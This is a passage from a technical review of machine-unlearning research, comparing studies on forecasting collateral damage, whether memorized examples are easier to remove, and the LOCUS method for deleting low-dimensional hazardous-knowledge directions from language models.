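The forecast is a regression that predicts the damage ratio from 80 features. Some features describe either the forget set or the evaluation set alone, such as the length of its passages and how similar they are to one another. The rest compare the two sets, for example by the distance and angle between their centres. Su and colleagues tried ridge regression, which is linear, as well as random forests and boosted trees, which both combine many decision trees.

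### Accuracy on unseen domains

Su and colleagues tested their regressions on topics left out of training, because forget sets from the same topic resemble each other and may share passages, which would have made a random split too easy a test. They set aside one of the ten topics and ran a leave-one-domain-out test on the other nine. In this test, they trained on forget sets from eight topics, predicted the damage from unlearning the ninth, and repeated this until each of the nine had been held out once. They then tested the regressions on the tenth topic.

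The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in damage that the predictions account for. A value of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average.

| Model and method | Leave one out: ridge | Leave one out: forest | Leave one out: boosted | Tenth topic: ridge | Tenth topic: forest | Tenth topic: boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
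| Llama, NPO | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

All of these values are well above zero, so some of the damage can be predicted from text before unlearning. But the accuracy depends heavily on the unlearning method and the type of regression. For gradient ascent on Qwen, the score for boosted trees fell from 0.87 to 0.26 on the tenth topic, while the score for ridge regression barely changed.

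A developer can't know in advance which regression will do best on a new topic. If they always chose the one that did best in the leave-one-domain-out test, the six values on the tenth topic would be 0.57, 0.56, 0.82, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.87 (in the table's order). These values are a fairer estimate of real performance than the best value in each row, but they come from a single topic with ten forget sets, so another topic could give quite different values.

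The leave-one-domain-out scores may also be slightly optimistic. Su and colleagues describe splitting the data by forget set, so a topic held out as a forget set could still appear in training as an evaluation set. Decision trees could then learn which sets of text are fragile under any unlearning, which wouldn't help with new text.

NPO was the hardest method to forecast, possibly because it changed the models so little. NPO and UNDIAL raised average perplexity on the forget set by only 5% to 65%. When the rise is 5%, the damage ratio has a denominator of about 0.05, so an error of 0.01 in the numerator changes the ratio by 0.2. This can't be the whole explanation, because UNDIAL also caused small changes and was the easiest to forecast.

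Exact predictions matter less to a developer who only wants to know which runs to check first. Su and colleagues report that, in the leave-one-domain-out test, the best regression predicted the damage from gradient ascent with a rank correlation of 0.93. The corresponding figures were 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL and at least 0.51 for NPO.

The rankings were worse on the tenth topic. They were still informative for UNDIAL and for gradient ascent, where they were notably better on Qwen than on Llama, but they worsened more sharply for NPO. A developer with a new topic can therefore expect a rank correlation below 0.93.

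Su and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts change with the amount of high-risk text, by mixing high-risk and low-risk blocks of evaluation text in different proportions without retraining the regressions. The predicted damage rose steadily with the share of high-risk blocks for all three unlearning methods, while resampling the blocks at random changed it little.

### The geometry of a different model

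Su and colleagues computed these features from the raw text and from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small separate network that turns a passage into a vector of 384 numbers representing its meaning. They used the same vectors to define the ten topics. None of the features come from the representations of Llama or Qwen.

A given pair of texts therefore has the same features whichever model a developer wants to change. Wybitul and colleagues trained six models on the same text and found that gradient ascent did about a quarter as much damage in those that kept biology separate. A forecast based on the MiniLM vectors would predict the same damage for all six.

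PreUnlearn shows that collateral damage follows similarity of meaning. This is useful in practice because a small embedding model can measure that similarity with little compute. The result supports the idea that internal geometry predicts damage, but only to the extent that models place texts with similar meanings close together. Features from the target model might forecast damage better, since they could reflect how that model organises its knowledge, but PreUnlearn doesn't test this.

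### Do spread-out forget sets do more harm or less?

Patil and colleagues found more damage from forget sets with high variance, but Su and colleagues conclude that long, homogeneous forget sets have the broader effect. They base this on a ridge regression in which the 90th percentile of similarity between a forget set's passages has a coefficient of 0.061.

The two studies measure damage differently. Patil and colleagues measured utility after a fixed number of epochs, while Su and colleagues divided damage by forgetting. A linear model like Dolgova and Stich's shows how much the choice of measure can matter.

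Suppose the forget set has $n$ vectors of length one with average $\bar x$, so that $\lVert\bar x\rVert=\sqrt{1-V}=s$. A small step of gradient ascent that pushes on all of them equally changes the weights by $\eta n\bar x$. The average forget score then shifts by $\eta n s^2$. The score of a retained vector of length one, at an angle $\phi$ to $\bar x$, shifts by $\eta n s\cos\phi$. Dividing the second shift by the first gives

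$$\frac{\text{retained shift}}{\text{forget shift}}=\frac{\cos\phi}{s}.$$

When a tight set with $s=0.8$ and a loose one with $s=0.4$ lie at the same angle to the retained vector, one step on the tight set shifts the retained score twice as far as one step on the loose set. But the tight set's examples reinforce one another, so it needs a smaller update to produce the same amount of forgetting, and that update shifts the retained score only half as far as the loose set's does.

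In this model, measuring damage after a fixed number of steps makes tight sets look worse, and dividing damage by forgetting makes loose sets look worse. Each study found the opposite of what the model predicts for its own measure, so the difference in measures doesn't explain why they disagree. Patil and colleagues' result is easier to explain than the finding about homogeneous sets, because their gradient ascent runs ended with almost everything forgotten, which made them close to an equal-forgetting comparison.

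A better explanation is that the two results measure different things. Patil and colleagues report a plain correlation between variance and damage, while a regression coefficient estimates the effect of one feature with the others, including the distance between centres, held fixed. If variance causes damage by bringing the forget set closer to retained knowledge, holding that distance fixed removes the harmful part of its effect.

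For example, suppose damage equals twice the overlap minus half the spread, and each unit of spread adds half a unit of overlap. Adding a unit of spread then raises damage by 0.5 in total, but a regression of damage on both overlap and spread would give spread a coefficient of −0.5. The entanglement score of Zhao and colleagues similarly ties overlap to spread, since it divides the variance of the two sets by the distances of their centres from the overall mean.

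PreUnlearn's own features are connected in this way. MiniLM's vectors normally have length one, so a tight set has a centre further from the origin. If $s_f$ and $s_e$ are the lengths of the two centres and $\phi$ is the angle between them, the squared distance between the centres is

$$s_f^2+s_e^2-2s_fs_e\cos\phi .$$

If $s_e^2=0.3$ and $\cos\phi=0.2$, tightening the forget set so that $s_f^2$ rises from 0.2 to 0.4 increases the distance between the centres from 0.63 to 0.75, even though neither centre changes direction. In the regression, greater distance goes with less damage (a coefficient of −0.077). The positive coefficient on similarity may partly correct for this, so a more homogeneous forget set could increase or decrease damage overall. Su and colleagues could settle the question by publishing the plain correlation between homogeneity and damage.

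The 90th percentile is also an odd measure of homogeneity when other features already measure the typical similarity between passages. If typical similarity is held fixed, a higher 90th percentile means that some pairs are unusually alike, so the set could be less uniform.

The coefficient is probably less certain than its reported $z$ value of 10.6 suggests, because a feature of the forget set has the same value in every pair that includes that set. If errors were perfectly correlated across the roughly 100 pairs for each forget set, standard errors that assume independence would be ten times too small, and the $z$ value would drop to about 1. The real correction is probably smaller, but ten topics provide limited evidence about a property of topics.

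Text length may also contribute to the disagreement. Median passage length had the largest $z$ value of the forget-set features, and longer passages were associated with more damage. Vectors for long passages tend to be more alike because they average over more words, so length and homogeneity are hard to separate. CounterFact questions are all short, with single-token answers, so length can hardly have affected Patil and colleagues' main results.

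The variances in the two studies may measure different properties. Near the end of a network, the representation of a question's last token largely determines the next word, so UPCORE's variance probably reflects the variety of answers as well as of subjects. One of its topics covers the locations of places, with answers such as Boston, Japan and Asia. A topic whose answers are all languages might have a lower variance even if its questions ranged more widely. MiniLM's vectors, by contrast, represent whole passages and are unrelated to the target model's next word.

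Patil and colleagues measured variance at the penultimate layer but changed the weights only at layer 7, which they chose because it preserved the most utility in a separate test. Measuring the variance at layer 7 would show whether the correlation depends on the layer.

If variance acts through overlap, pruning outliers should help closely related facts most. UPCORE's results are mixed. Of its five AUC scores, the one for neighbouring facts gained the most over random pruning with gradient ascent, the third most with refusal and the least with NPO. Patil and colleagues chose outliers without looking at retained knowledge, so the examples they pruned may have been close to a neighbouring topic or far from everything else.

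### Relations between sets

The evidence about spread is weaker than the evidence that the relation between the two sets matters more than the shape of either. In PreUnlearn's regression, the distance between the sets' centres had by far the largest $z$ value in magnitude, −33. Dolgova and Stich also found a link between closeness and damage in image classifiers, using the classifiers' own representations.

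Average scores can hide severe damage to a small group of related examples, so *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) separately tests retained examples that resemble the forget set. A single utility score like the one in UPCORE's main correlation could rank two forget sets wrongly if unlearning one of them caused such damage.

Still, some of the damage may depend on each set separately. *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024) studied which earlier examples a model forgets when it learns new ones in ordinary fine-tuning, and found that simple low-rank patterns dominate. In a rank-one pattern, the simplest kind, the damage is how strongly the new material causes forgetting multiplied by how easily the old material is forgotten, regardless of how the two are related.

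PreUnlearn found that damage was consistently greatest within a topic, but some forget topics did more harm to everything else, and some evaluation topics were more vulnerable. A good forecast probably needs features that describe each topic individually as well as features that describe how the forget and evaluation topics are related.

### Have other researchers found the same?

No one seems to have directly replicated either forecast. *GRACE* (Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that uses gradients to choose forget and retain examples. It cites UPCORE but compares its method with two others.

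UPCORE assumes that a developer can leave out some of the forget set without losing much forgetting. The closest independent check is *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*. In it, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training on a random 5% of the forget set for more epochs removed WMDP's knowledge about as well as training on the full set. This supports UPCORE's assumption, at least on benchmarks as repetitive as WMDP.

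Another method, Moderate, chose examples by geometry. It sorted the forget set into four clusters using the original model's penultimate-layer representations, then kept the examples whose distance from their cluster's centre was closest to the median. This excludes both outliers and the most central examples.

On WMDP with Zephyr-7B, Moderate selection gave higher MMLU accuracy than random selection in three of eight comparisons, lower accuracy in four and equal accuracy in one. The comparisons covered RMU and NPO, on biology and cybersecurity, with 5% or 10% of the examples kept. Most differences were small. The largest gain from Moderate was two points, for NPO on biology with 5% of the examples.

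On MUSE's Harry Potter books, Moderate did much worse than random selection with RMU. When each method kept 10% of the examples, the model scored 33.4 on retained knowledge with Moderate and 56.7 with random selection. But Moderate also led to a lower score on the forgotten knowledge, 9.0 compared with 23.9, so some of the extra damage may have come from extra forgetting. With NPO, both selections produced complete forgetting, and Moderate preserved more of the retained knowledge, scoring 36.6 compared with 29.1.

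These results give no general support for choosing forget examples by their distance from a centre. They don't refute UPCORE, which drops only the outliers and keeps 90% of the forget set, whereas Pal and colleagues kept so few examples that redundancy in the forget set may have mattered more than its shape.

*Ready2Unlearn* (2025) offers weak support for the idea that varied forget sets do more harm. It describes a way of training models that makes later unlearning easier. In one test on handwritten digits, accuracy on the retained digits fell at first and then levelled off as the researchers increased the number of digits in the forget set.

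That experiment measured diversity by counting classes, not by measuring the spread of representations. Adding a digit to the forget set also leaves fewer digits to retain and probably makes the forget set larger, so the test doesn't isolate diversity. All the models had also received the special training, in which preparing to forget more digits competes with preserving the others. A model without that training might respond differently.

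## Is memorized material easier or harder to remove?

In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Zhao and colleagues, memorization scores averaged 0.08 in the low-overlap forget set and 0.39 in the high-overlap one, so memorization may account for some of the difficulty they attributed to overlap. Researchers disagree about whether memorized material is harder or easier to remove, partly because they define "memorized" and "removed" differently.

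### The memorization score

Zhao and colleagues use a score that Vitaly Feldman introduced in 2020. For a training algorithm $A$, a dataset $D$ and an example $i$ with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, it is

$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus i)}[f(x_i)=y_i].$$

An example's memorization score is the accuracy of models on that example when it was in their training data, minus the accuracy when it wasn't. Suppose a researcher trains 100 classifiers with an odd photo of a cat seen from behind, and another 100 without it. If 98 of the first group and 15 of the second label it "cat", its score is 0.83. An ordinary cat photo that 100 and 97 of them get right scores 0.03, because classifiers can learn its label from the other cat photos. Images with high scores tend to be atypical or mislabeled.

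Computing the memorization scores for CIFAR-10 took roughly as long as 950 retrainings, so a developer with enough compute to do this could retrain instead. Zhao and colleagues propose a faster substitute, the model's confidence in the correct label averaged over all of training. Its rank correlation with the memorization score was −0.80 on CIFAR-10 and −0.91 on CIFAR-100, and computing it took 17% and 8% as long as one retraining, respectively. Both measures are available before unlearning, but the confidence measure requires a record of the original training run.

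### Recited text and intrinsic dimension

Verbatim recitation is different from having a high memorization score. A language model recites a passage if, given the opening, it reproduces the rest word for word. A model may well recite a software licence that appears thousands of times in its training data, but each copy would have a memorization score near zero because removing just that copy would change almost nothing. A classifier can also memorize an image's label without being able to reproduce the image.

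Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, tested whether geometry is related to recitation. Arnold used 1,000 passages of 150 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of training text, and four models from the GPT-Neo family with about 0.1 to 6 billion parameters. Arnold grouped the passages by how many exact copies the Pile contained, treated each passage's tokens as a cloud of points, and estimated the cloud's intrinsic dimension with TwoNN. For example, a website's privacy notice had a dimension of 2.08, and a description of a lakeside town had a dimension of 9.07.

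Among passages with fewer than ten copies, all four models recited low-dimensional passages more often than high-dimensional ones. With 10 to 100 copies, this trend was weaker in the large models and slightly reversed in the small ones. With more than 100 copies, dimension made almost no difference. Arnold shows these trends in charts without giving a correlation coefficient, so the strength of the relationship is uncertain.

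The representations came from BERT, a separate language model, rather than from the models that recited the passages. GPT-Neo's memorization of a passage therefore can't have lowered the dimension measured in BERT, but the result also concerns the text more than the geometry of the model that memorized it. Another explanation is that low-dimensional passages may have more near-copies, since privacy notices, for example, exist in thousands of slightly different versions. Arnold counted only exact copies and acknowledges that near-copies account for most memorized content in large collections.

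### Effective rank during pretraining

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured the geometry of the memorizing models themselves. They ran 15,000 web passages through checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia models and took the last layer's representation of each passage's final token. They computed the entropy-based effective rank of these representations. They call this measure RankMe, although they apply the formula to eigenvalues rather than singular values.

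The rank collapsed early in training, then expanded two- to threefold, then contracted again, while the training loss fell almost steadily. In Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, memorization rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or declined slightly. Accuracy on trivia questions rose mostly during the contraction.

"Memorization" has yet another meaning in this study. It is the rank correlation between the model's probabilities and those of a simple counting model. The counting model predicts each token from what followed the longest matching stretch of text in the training data. The correlation therefore measures how closely the model follows the statistics of common phrases, and those statistics hardly depend on any single example.

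Arnold links memorization to low dimension, while Li and colleagues link it to high rank. These results don't conflict, because Arnold used a nonlinear measure of each passage to compare passages, while Li and colleagues used a linear measure of a broad sample of text to compare stages of training. Neither study tested removal, so they can't show whether the geometry of memorized text makes it easier to unlearn.

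### Evidence that memorized images are harder to remove

Zhao and colleagues tested removal directly, using individual images. From CIFAR-10 they built three forget sets of 3,000 images each: those with the lowest memorization scores, those closest to 0.5 and those with the highest. The grades are on the same scale as in their overlap experiment, where 1 is a perfect match with a retrained model:

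| Method | Least memorized | Middle | Most memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Retain-set fine-tuning | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| SalUn | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Random labels | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

Most methods did worse on more memorized sets, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that memorization makes unlearning harder. SalUn and random labels, which both relabel the forget images, did best on the most memorized set. Both methods greatly lower accuracy on the forget images, which is appropriate when a model retrained without those images would get most of them wrong, but excessive when it would get them right.

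As in the overlap experiment, the grade also falls without any unlearning, here from 0.99 to 0.23. By definition, a model does much worse on an example with a high memorization score if it hasn't trained on it, so the original model had to change more.

To allow for this, we can compare the share of the gap between the original model's grade and a perfect 1 that each method closed. By this measure, the most memorized images responded best to unlearning, because every method closed a larger share of the gap on them than on the other sets. Retain-set fine-tuning closed 58% of the gap on the middle set and 69% on the most memorized set, gradient difference closed 39% and 56%, and SalUn closed 13% and 85%. On the least memorized set, every method did more harm than good, scoring below the original model.

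Zhao and colleagues' accuracy results show the same pattern. Unlearning substantially lowered accuracy on the most memorized images in the forget set, but with several methods accuracy stayed very high on the least memorized ones. In an appendix caption, they describe unlearning as more effective at removing the influence of examples that the model had memorized more.

The scores also help in choosing a method. In another test, Zhao and colleagues used a forget set with 1,000 images from each of three levels of memorization. Retain-set fine-tuning got a grade of 0.85 when they removed all 3,000 images at once, 0.71 when they removed them in three random groups, and 0.94 when they sorted the groups by memorization. They got 0.97 by leaving the least memorized images alone, using fine-tuning for the middle group and using SalUn for the most memorized.

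Overlap doesn't explain these results. On CIFAR-10, the entanglement scores of the three original sets were about 21,100, 32,800 and 14,700, from least to most memorized. Most methods got their lowest grades on the most memorized set, which would have been the easiest if overlap alone determined difficulty.

### The argument that memorized examples are easier to remove

Chang and Khanna (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*: "the more you memorize, the easier you forget". They ask whether a model undergoing unlearning leaves the solution it reached in training or falls back to it.

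They take the trained weights as the origin and assume that every example's loss is a quadratic bowl with its lowest point there. When the weights have moved to $w$, example $i$ has the gradient $H_iw$. Here $H_i$ is the example's Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply its loss curves in each direction. Gradient difference with step size $\eta$, batches of $B$ examples and a weight of $\alpha$ on forgetting then gives

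$$w_{k+1}=\Big[I-\frac{\eta(1-\alpha)}{B}\sum_{r}H_r+\frac{\eta\alpha}{B}\sum_{f}H_f\Big]w_k ,$$

where the sums run over the retained and forget examples in the current batches. If the average squared length of $w$ grows without limit, the model escapes from the old solution, and Chang and Khanna count this as successful unlearning. If it shrinks to zero, the model returns to where it started.

The outcome depends on coherence, which measures how well the curvatures of different examples align. For a single set of $n$ examples, it is

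$$\sigma=\frac{\lambda_{\max}(S)}{\max_i\lambda_{\max}(H_i)},\qquad S_{ij}=\lVert H_i^{1/2}H_j^{1/2}\rVert_F ,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. In a linear model with squared loss and inputs of length one, $S_{ij}$ is proportional to the absolute cosine of the angle between inputs $i$ and $j$. Coherence is then 1 if all the inputs are perpendicular and $n$ if they are all parallel.

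Unlearning involves a retain set and a forget set, so Chang and Khanna pair every retained example with every forget example and take a weighted average of their Hessians, $D_{rf}$. When the sets are the same size, this average is $(1-\alpha)H_r+\alpha H_f$. They compute coherence across all pairs with the same formula, using $D_{rf}$ in place of $H_i$. Alignment within the retain set, within the forget set or between the two can each raise coherence.

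With $D$ for the average of all the $D_{rf}$, and $n_r$ and $n_f$ for the sizes of the two sets, the model escapes if

$$\lambda_{\max}(D)\ge\frac{\sqrt2\,\sigma}{\eta\left((1-\alpha)n_f\sqrt{n_r/B-1}+\alpha n_r\sqrt{n_f/B-1}\right)} .$$

With 50 examples in each set, batches of 5 and $\alpha=0.1$, the right-hand side is about $0.0094\,\sigma/\eta$. Doubling the coherence doubles the curvature needed to escape, because escape depends on randomness in the batches. If all examples push the model in similar directions, the updates vary too little from batch to batch to move the model out of the minimum. With full batches there is no randomness, and the threshold becomes infinite.

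A second theorem shows that the threshold can't be improved much in general. Chang and Khanna ran simulations with 50 examples per set and 1,000 updates, counting a run as an escape if the weights had grown a thousandfold. The boundary between escape and return closely matched the theory.

The link between coherence and memorization comes from a study of a small image network and artificial data. Each example has one patch of random noise and one patch containing a signal shared by all examples, except that its sign varies with the label. When the signal is weak, the network fits its training data by memorizing the noise. Random noise vectors are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions (in 1,000 dimensions their cosine is typically about 0.03), so the examples' curvatures align poorly, and this lower coherence makes escape easier.

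The proof supports this story only weakly. It gives upper bounds on coherence for very weak and very strong signals, and the second bound is larger by a factor of

$$1+\frac{2\sqrt{ab}}{a+b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the weights on the retained and forget examples. This factor is never more than 2. A comparison of upper bounds doesn't prove that the actual coherence differs, and a twofold difference would shift the threshold only twofold.

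The experiments are more persuasive about the speed of unlearning. Chang and Khanna trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 images with added noise and then unlearned 10% of the training set. Before unlearning, the average loss on the forget set was about 0.002 at all three noise levels. After 400 steps, it was 1.4 with the least noise, 2.4 with the middle level and 5.5 with the most, with standard deviations of 1.3 to 1.9. The loss rose fastest for the networks trained on the noisiest images, and those networks had presumably memorized the most.

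Chang and Khanna also argue that low coherence allows forgetting with less harm to retained data, but they report only the loss on the forget set in their memorization experiments. Adding noise to the inputs would make a network memorize its retained images too, which might be just as fragile. In their simulations, the retain and forget sets had identical curvatures, so every escape must have raised the loss on both.

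### Can both be right?

Both groups removed images from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, so the task doesn't explain their disagreement. But they measured memorization differently. Zhao and colleagues compared more and less memorized images within one model, while Chang and Khanna compared models trained on data with different amounts of noise.

Whether memorized images are easier or harder to remove depends mainly on how success is defined. Zhao and colleagues judge it by how close the model ends up to a retrained one, and memorized images start further from that goal. Chang and Khanna judge it by how readily the model leaves its old solution, which it seems to do readily for memorized images. These findings are compatible, because a memorized image can have further to go and still move faster.

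Unlearning tends to leave a model accurate on typical images. When Zhao and colleagues removed images in stages, starting with the least memorized, SalUn at first lowered accuracy on those images, but later stages raised it again. Gradient difference never lowered it, whatever the order of removal. Developers need to do almost nothing about such images if they want to match a retrained model, but making the model fail on them is hard because it keeps learning the same pattern from the retained data. Hazardous knowledge may be similarly hard to remove if harmless texts imply much of it.

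Neither experiment compares the collateral damage from high- and low-memorization sets at equal forgetting.

Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, agree with Zhao and colleagues that highly memorized forget sets are the difficult ones, but find that deliberately overfitting to those examples can help erase them. Their method trains one part of the model on the retained images, toward flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, and optimizes the other part toward sharp minima on the forget set. They report state-of-the-art results, especially on highly memorized images. One explanation is that the split keeps the forget set from influencing the weights that other images depend on, much as Wybitul and colleagues' training procedure did for biology.

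### Facts in language models

There is less evidence from language models. Liu and colleagues describe highly memorized examples as much harder to erase, but the systematic test they cite is Zhao and colleagues' work on images. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) compares language models of different sizes. Larger models had a greater advantage in recalling target text in its original wording than in responding to paraphrased prompts. After unlearning with either of the two methods tested, scores for remaining target knowledge fell in a similar range at every model size. Greater verbatim memorization therefore didn't prevent removal, although models of different sizes also differ in many other ways.

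In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) found that facts learned in several wordings are easier to remove than facts learned in one. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Gemma2-2B on facts about fictitious people, using either one sentence per fact or three paraphrases. On the main dataset, which has 862 facts about 100 people, Llama2-7B gave the right answer an average probability of 0.47 in an unseen wording after learning one sentence per fact, and 0.68 after learning three.

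They then unlearned 100 of the facts, or the facts about two authors in a version of TOFU. They used gradient ascent and task vectors. The task vector method trains a copy of the model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in the weights. Like Patil and colleagues, they measured the area under a curve of retained against forgotten knowledge, but expressed both as a share of their starting values. The area is 0.5 if both decline at the same rate and 1 if only the target knowledge disappears.

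Training on paraphrases gave an equal or larger area in 19 of the 24 comparisons that used new wordings, with an average gain of 0.03. Wu and colleagues count 44 out of 48, but they include an unnormalised area, which favours models that start out more accurate on the facts. Facts tied to a single wording were thus slightly harder to remove selectively. The cause is uncertain, because training on paraphrases also meant training on more text about each fact.

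The surrounding text made a larger difference. In another version, the models learned from paragraphs that wove together all the facts about one person, and Wu and colleagues then made the models unlearn scattered facts. Most areas were close to 0.5, so the neighbouring facts disappeared almost as quickly as the targets. Writing the paragraphs as separate sentences raised the area by 0.09 to 0.14. Unlearning everything about 12 people, instead of scattered facts, raised it by 0.02 to 0.13.

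Removing one fact therefore seems to remove others that the model learned with it, which resembles the effect of overlapping representations. Wu and colleagues didn't measure representations, so it is unclear whether learning facts in the same paragraph also brings their representations closer together.

### Why unlearning can require memorization

Memorization of the retained data can also matter. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) study unlearning methods that use only the trained model and the forget set, such as plain gradient ascent, and prove that such a method can't always match retraining.

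The simplest example is a learner that stores the smallest positive example it has seen. It stores 3 whether it was trained on 3, 5 and 9 or on 3, 8 and 9. Retraining without the 3 would give 5 in the first case and 8 in the second. But a forget-only method receives the same model and the same request to forget 3 in both cases, so it can't match retraining in both.

To support such requests, the model would have to store more about its training data than ordinary learning needs. Radić and colleagues measure the stored information as the mutual information between the model and the dataset. For a dataset of $n$ points from a domain of size $N$, the ordinary threshold learner stores about $\log(N/n)$ bits. Supporting the removal of up to $m$ points, where $m$ is at most half of $n$, takes on the order of $m\log(N/n)$ bits. If $N/n$ is 1,024 and $m$ is 100, this means 1,000 bits instead of 10,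 up to a constant factor.

This theorem doesn't settle whether memorized examples are easier or harder to remove. Under the theorem, the model must memorize the retained data that would determine the answer once the forget set is removed. A method that can train on the retain set gets this information directly from the data, so the model doesn't need to store it. The theorem also covers the worst case over all datasets, so forget-only methods may still work well on particular ones.

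### Rules and exceptions

Exceptions to a rule are a clear example of what a model has to memorize, because the rule gives the wrong answer for them. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how small networks represent exceptions. The researchers use "unlearning" to mean outgrowing an overly simple rule through further training, not removing knowledge.

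The task was to classify eight imaginary bugs that differed in three two-valued features. Classifying by one of the features gave the right answer for six bugs and the wrong answer for the other two. Networks with 32 hidden units first learned this rule and misclassified the two exceptions. Across 207 networks, the participation ratio of the final representations had a correlation of 0.70 with accuracy on the exceptions.

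Rubruck and colleagues then changed the geometry before training on the task by pretraining some networks on a one-feature rule and others on a rule that required combining two features. The participation ratio was 1.09 in the first group and 2.93 in the second. Both groups then learned the task with exceptions mixed in from the start. Near the end of training, accuracy on the exceptions was 70.8% in the first group and 73.8% in the second. Gradually introducing exceptions raised test accuracy on them by 5.1 points in the first group and 1.8 in the second.

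When the researchers froze the hidden layer to prevent pretraining from compressing the representations, the gradual schedule helped both groups equally. This is better evidence of causation than the correlation alone. A low-dimensional representation made the exceptions harder to learn, though the effect on final accuracy was small.

The gradual schedule also pushed the two exceptions further apart along a direction of their own, with no detectable change along the direction that separated the rule-following bugs. If larger models also store memorized exceptions in separate directions, an unlearning method might remove them with little damage to the general rule. But these networks had only eight inputs to learn, and nobody tried to remove any of them.

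## Do low-dimensional capabilities come out more cleanly?

In a linear model, removing a capability that uses few directions should do little damage, as long as other knowledge doesn't use the same directions. LOCUS, the method of Das and Roy, comes closest to testing this in language models. Before unlearning, it estimates the directions that a capability uses and measures how much they overlap with everything else. It then deletes those directions. Das and Roy tested it on topics rather than skills, applying it separately to WMDP's biology, cybersecurity and chemistry questions in Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-mini.

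### How LOCUS finds the directions

LOCUS starts with matched pairs. For each hazardous question, a language model writes a harmless one on the same topic, with similar structure, length and difficulty. Swapping activations between the two questions identifies the parts of the network that most affect the answer. For the inputs $a_h$ and $a_b$ that the two questions send into one of the selected weight matrices $W$, the method then computes

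$$\delta_i=a_h^{(i)}-a_b^{(i)},\qquad C_\Delta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\delta_i\delta_i^\top .$$

The first $r$ eigenvectors of $C_\Delta$ span the capability subspace and form the columns of $V_h$. The utility subspace $V_u$ comes from a separate set of 2,048 harmless texts and consists of enough principal directions to explain 95% of the variance, up to 64. The overlap is again the average squared cosine of the principal angles, here taken over the capability's $r$ directions: $\Omega=\frac1r\lVert V_u^\top V_h\rVert_F^2$.

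Before deleting anything, LOCUS subtracts from each capability direction the part that lies in the utility subspace. If $Q$ is a set of perpendicular unit vectors spanning what is left, the new weights are

$$W'=W(I-\lambda QQ^\top).$$

At full strength ($\lambda=1$), the matrix's output does not depend on its input along any direction in $Q$. Since $\frac1r\lVert Q^\top V_h\rVert_F^2=1-\Omega$, the overlap $\Omega$ is exactly the share of the capability subspace that LOCUS leaves in place to protect other knowledge. A short round of training then suppresses the capability further. It changes only about 1% of the parameters in the selected matrices and avoids updates that would affect retained text.

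Across the nine combinations of model and topic, the overlap ranged from about 0.19 to 0.32, which Das and Roy call partial separation. In Qwen3-8B, where the inputs have 4,096 entries, a random subspace would have an overlap of 0.016 with a 64-dimensional utility subspace, so an overlap of 0.19 is about twelve times chance.

The values also depend on the limit of 64 directions. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar protected subspace, with a threshold of 0.95. That subspace grew from 4.0% of a layer's dimensions with 10 sample queries to 16.0% with 100 and 26.6% with 500, which is about 1,090 directions in a layer 4,096 wide. LOCUS's utility subspaces therefore probably all reached the limit, and a higher limit could only have raised the overlap.

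The matched pairs also narrow what "capability" means, because subtracting a harmless question on the same topic removes what the two questions have in common. The rank therefore describes how hazardous questions differ from harmless ones, not all of the model's biology knowledge. Some of that difference may be style, since LOCUS doesn't subtract the average difference. If the machine-written questions all read slightly differently from the originals, that difference in style would appear as a strong direction of its own.

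### Eight directions

Das and Roy repeated the removal with different numbers of directions. Deleting one direction lowered WMDP accuracy to about 52.4%, and deleting eight lowered it to 41.0%. Deleting sixteen gave 40.1%, and deleting 32 changed little more. The first eight directions held about 76% of the variance in the differences. A second version of the experiment, in their appendix, gave accuracies of 49.0%, 40.5% and 39.5% for 1, 8 and 32 directions.

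They conclude that the capability is effectively low-dimensional. But accuracy levelled off near 40%, well above the 25% expected from guessing, and adding directions didn't remove the remaining knowledge. That knowledge may lie in the part of the subspace that LOCUS protects, in parts of the network it doesn't edit, or in directions the matched pairs don't reveal. The low rank describes only the part of the capability that this intervention can remove.

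A test run after unlearning also suggests that some knowledge reaches the model's answers by another route. Das and Roy trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the correct biology answers from Qwen3-8B's hidden states. In the edited middle layers, the probes' accuracy fell to about 31.5%, but the model still answered 37.8% of the questions correctly.

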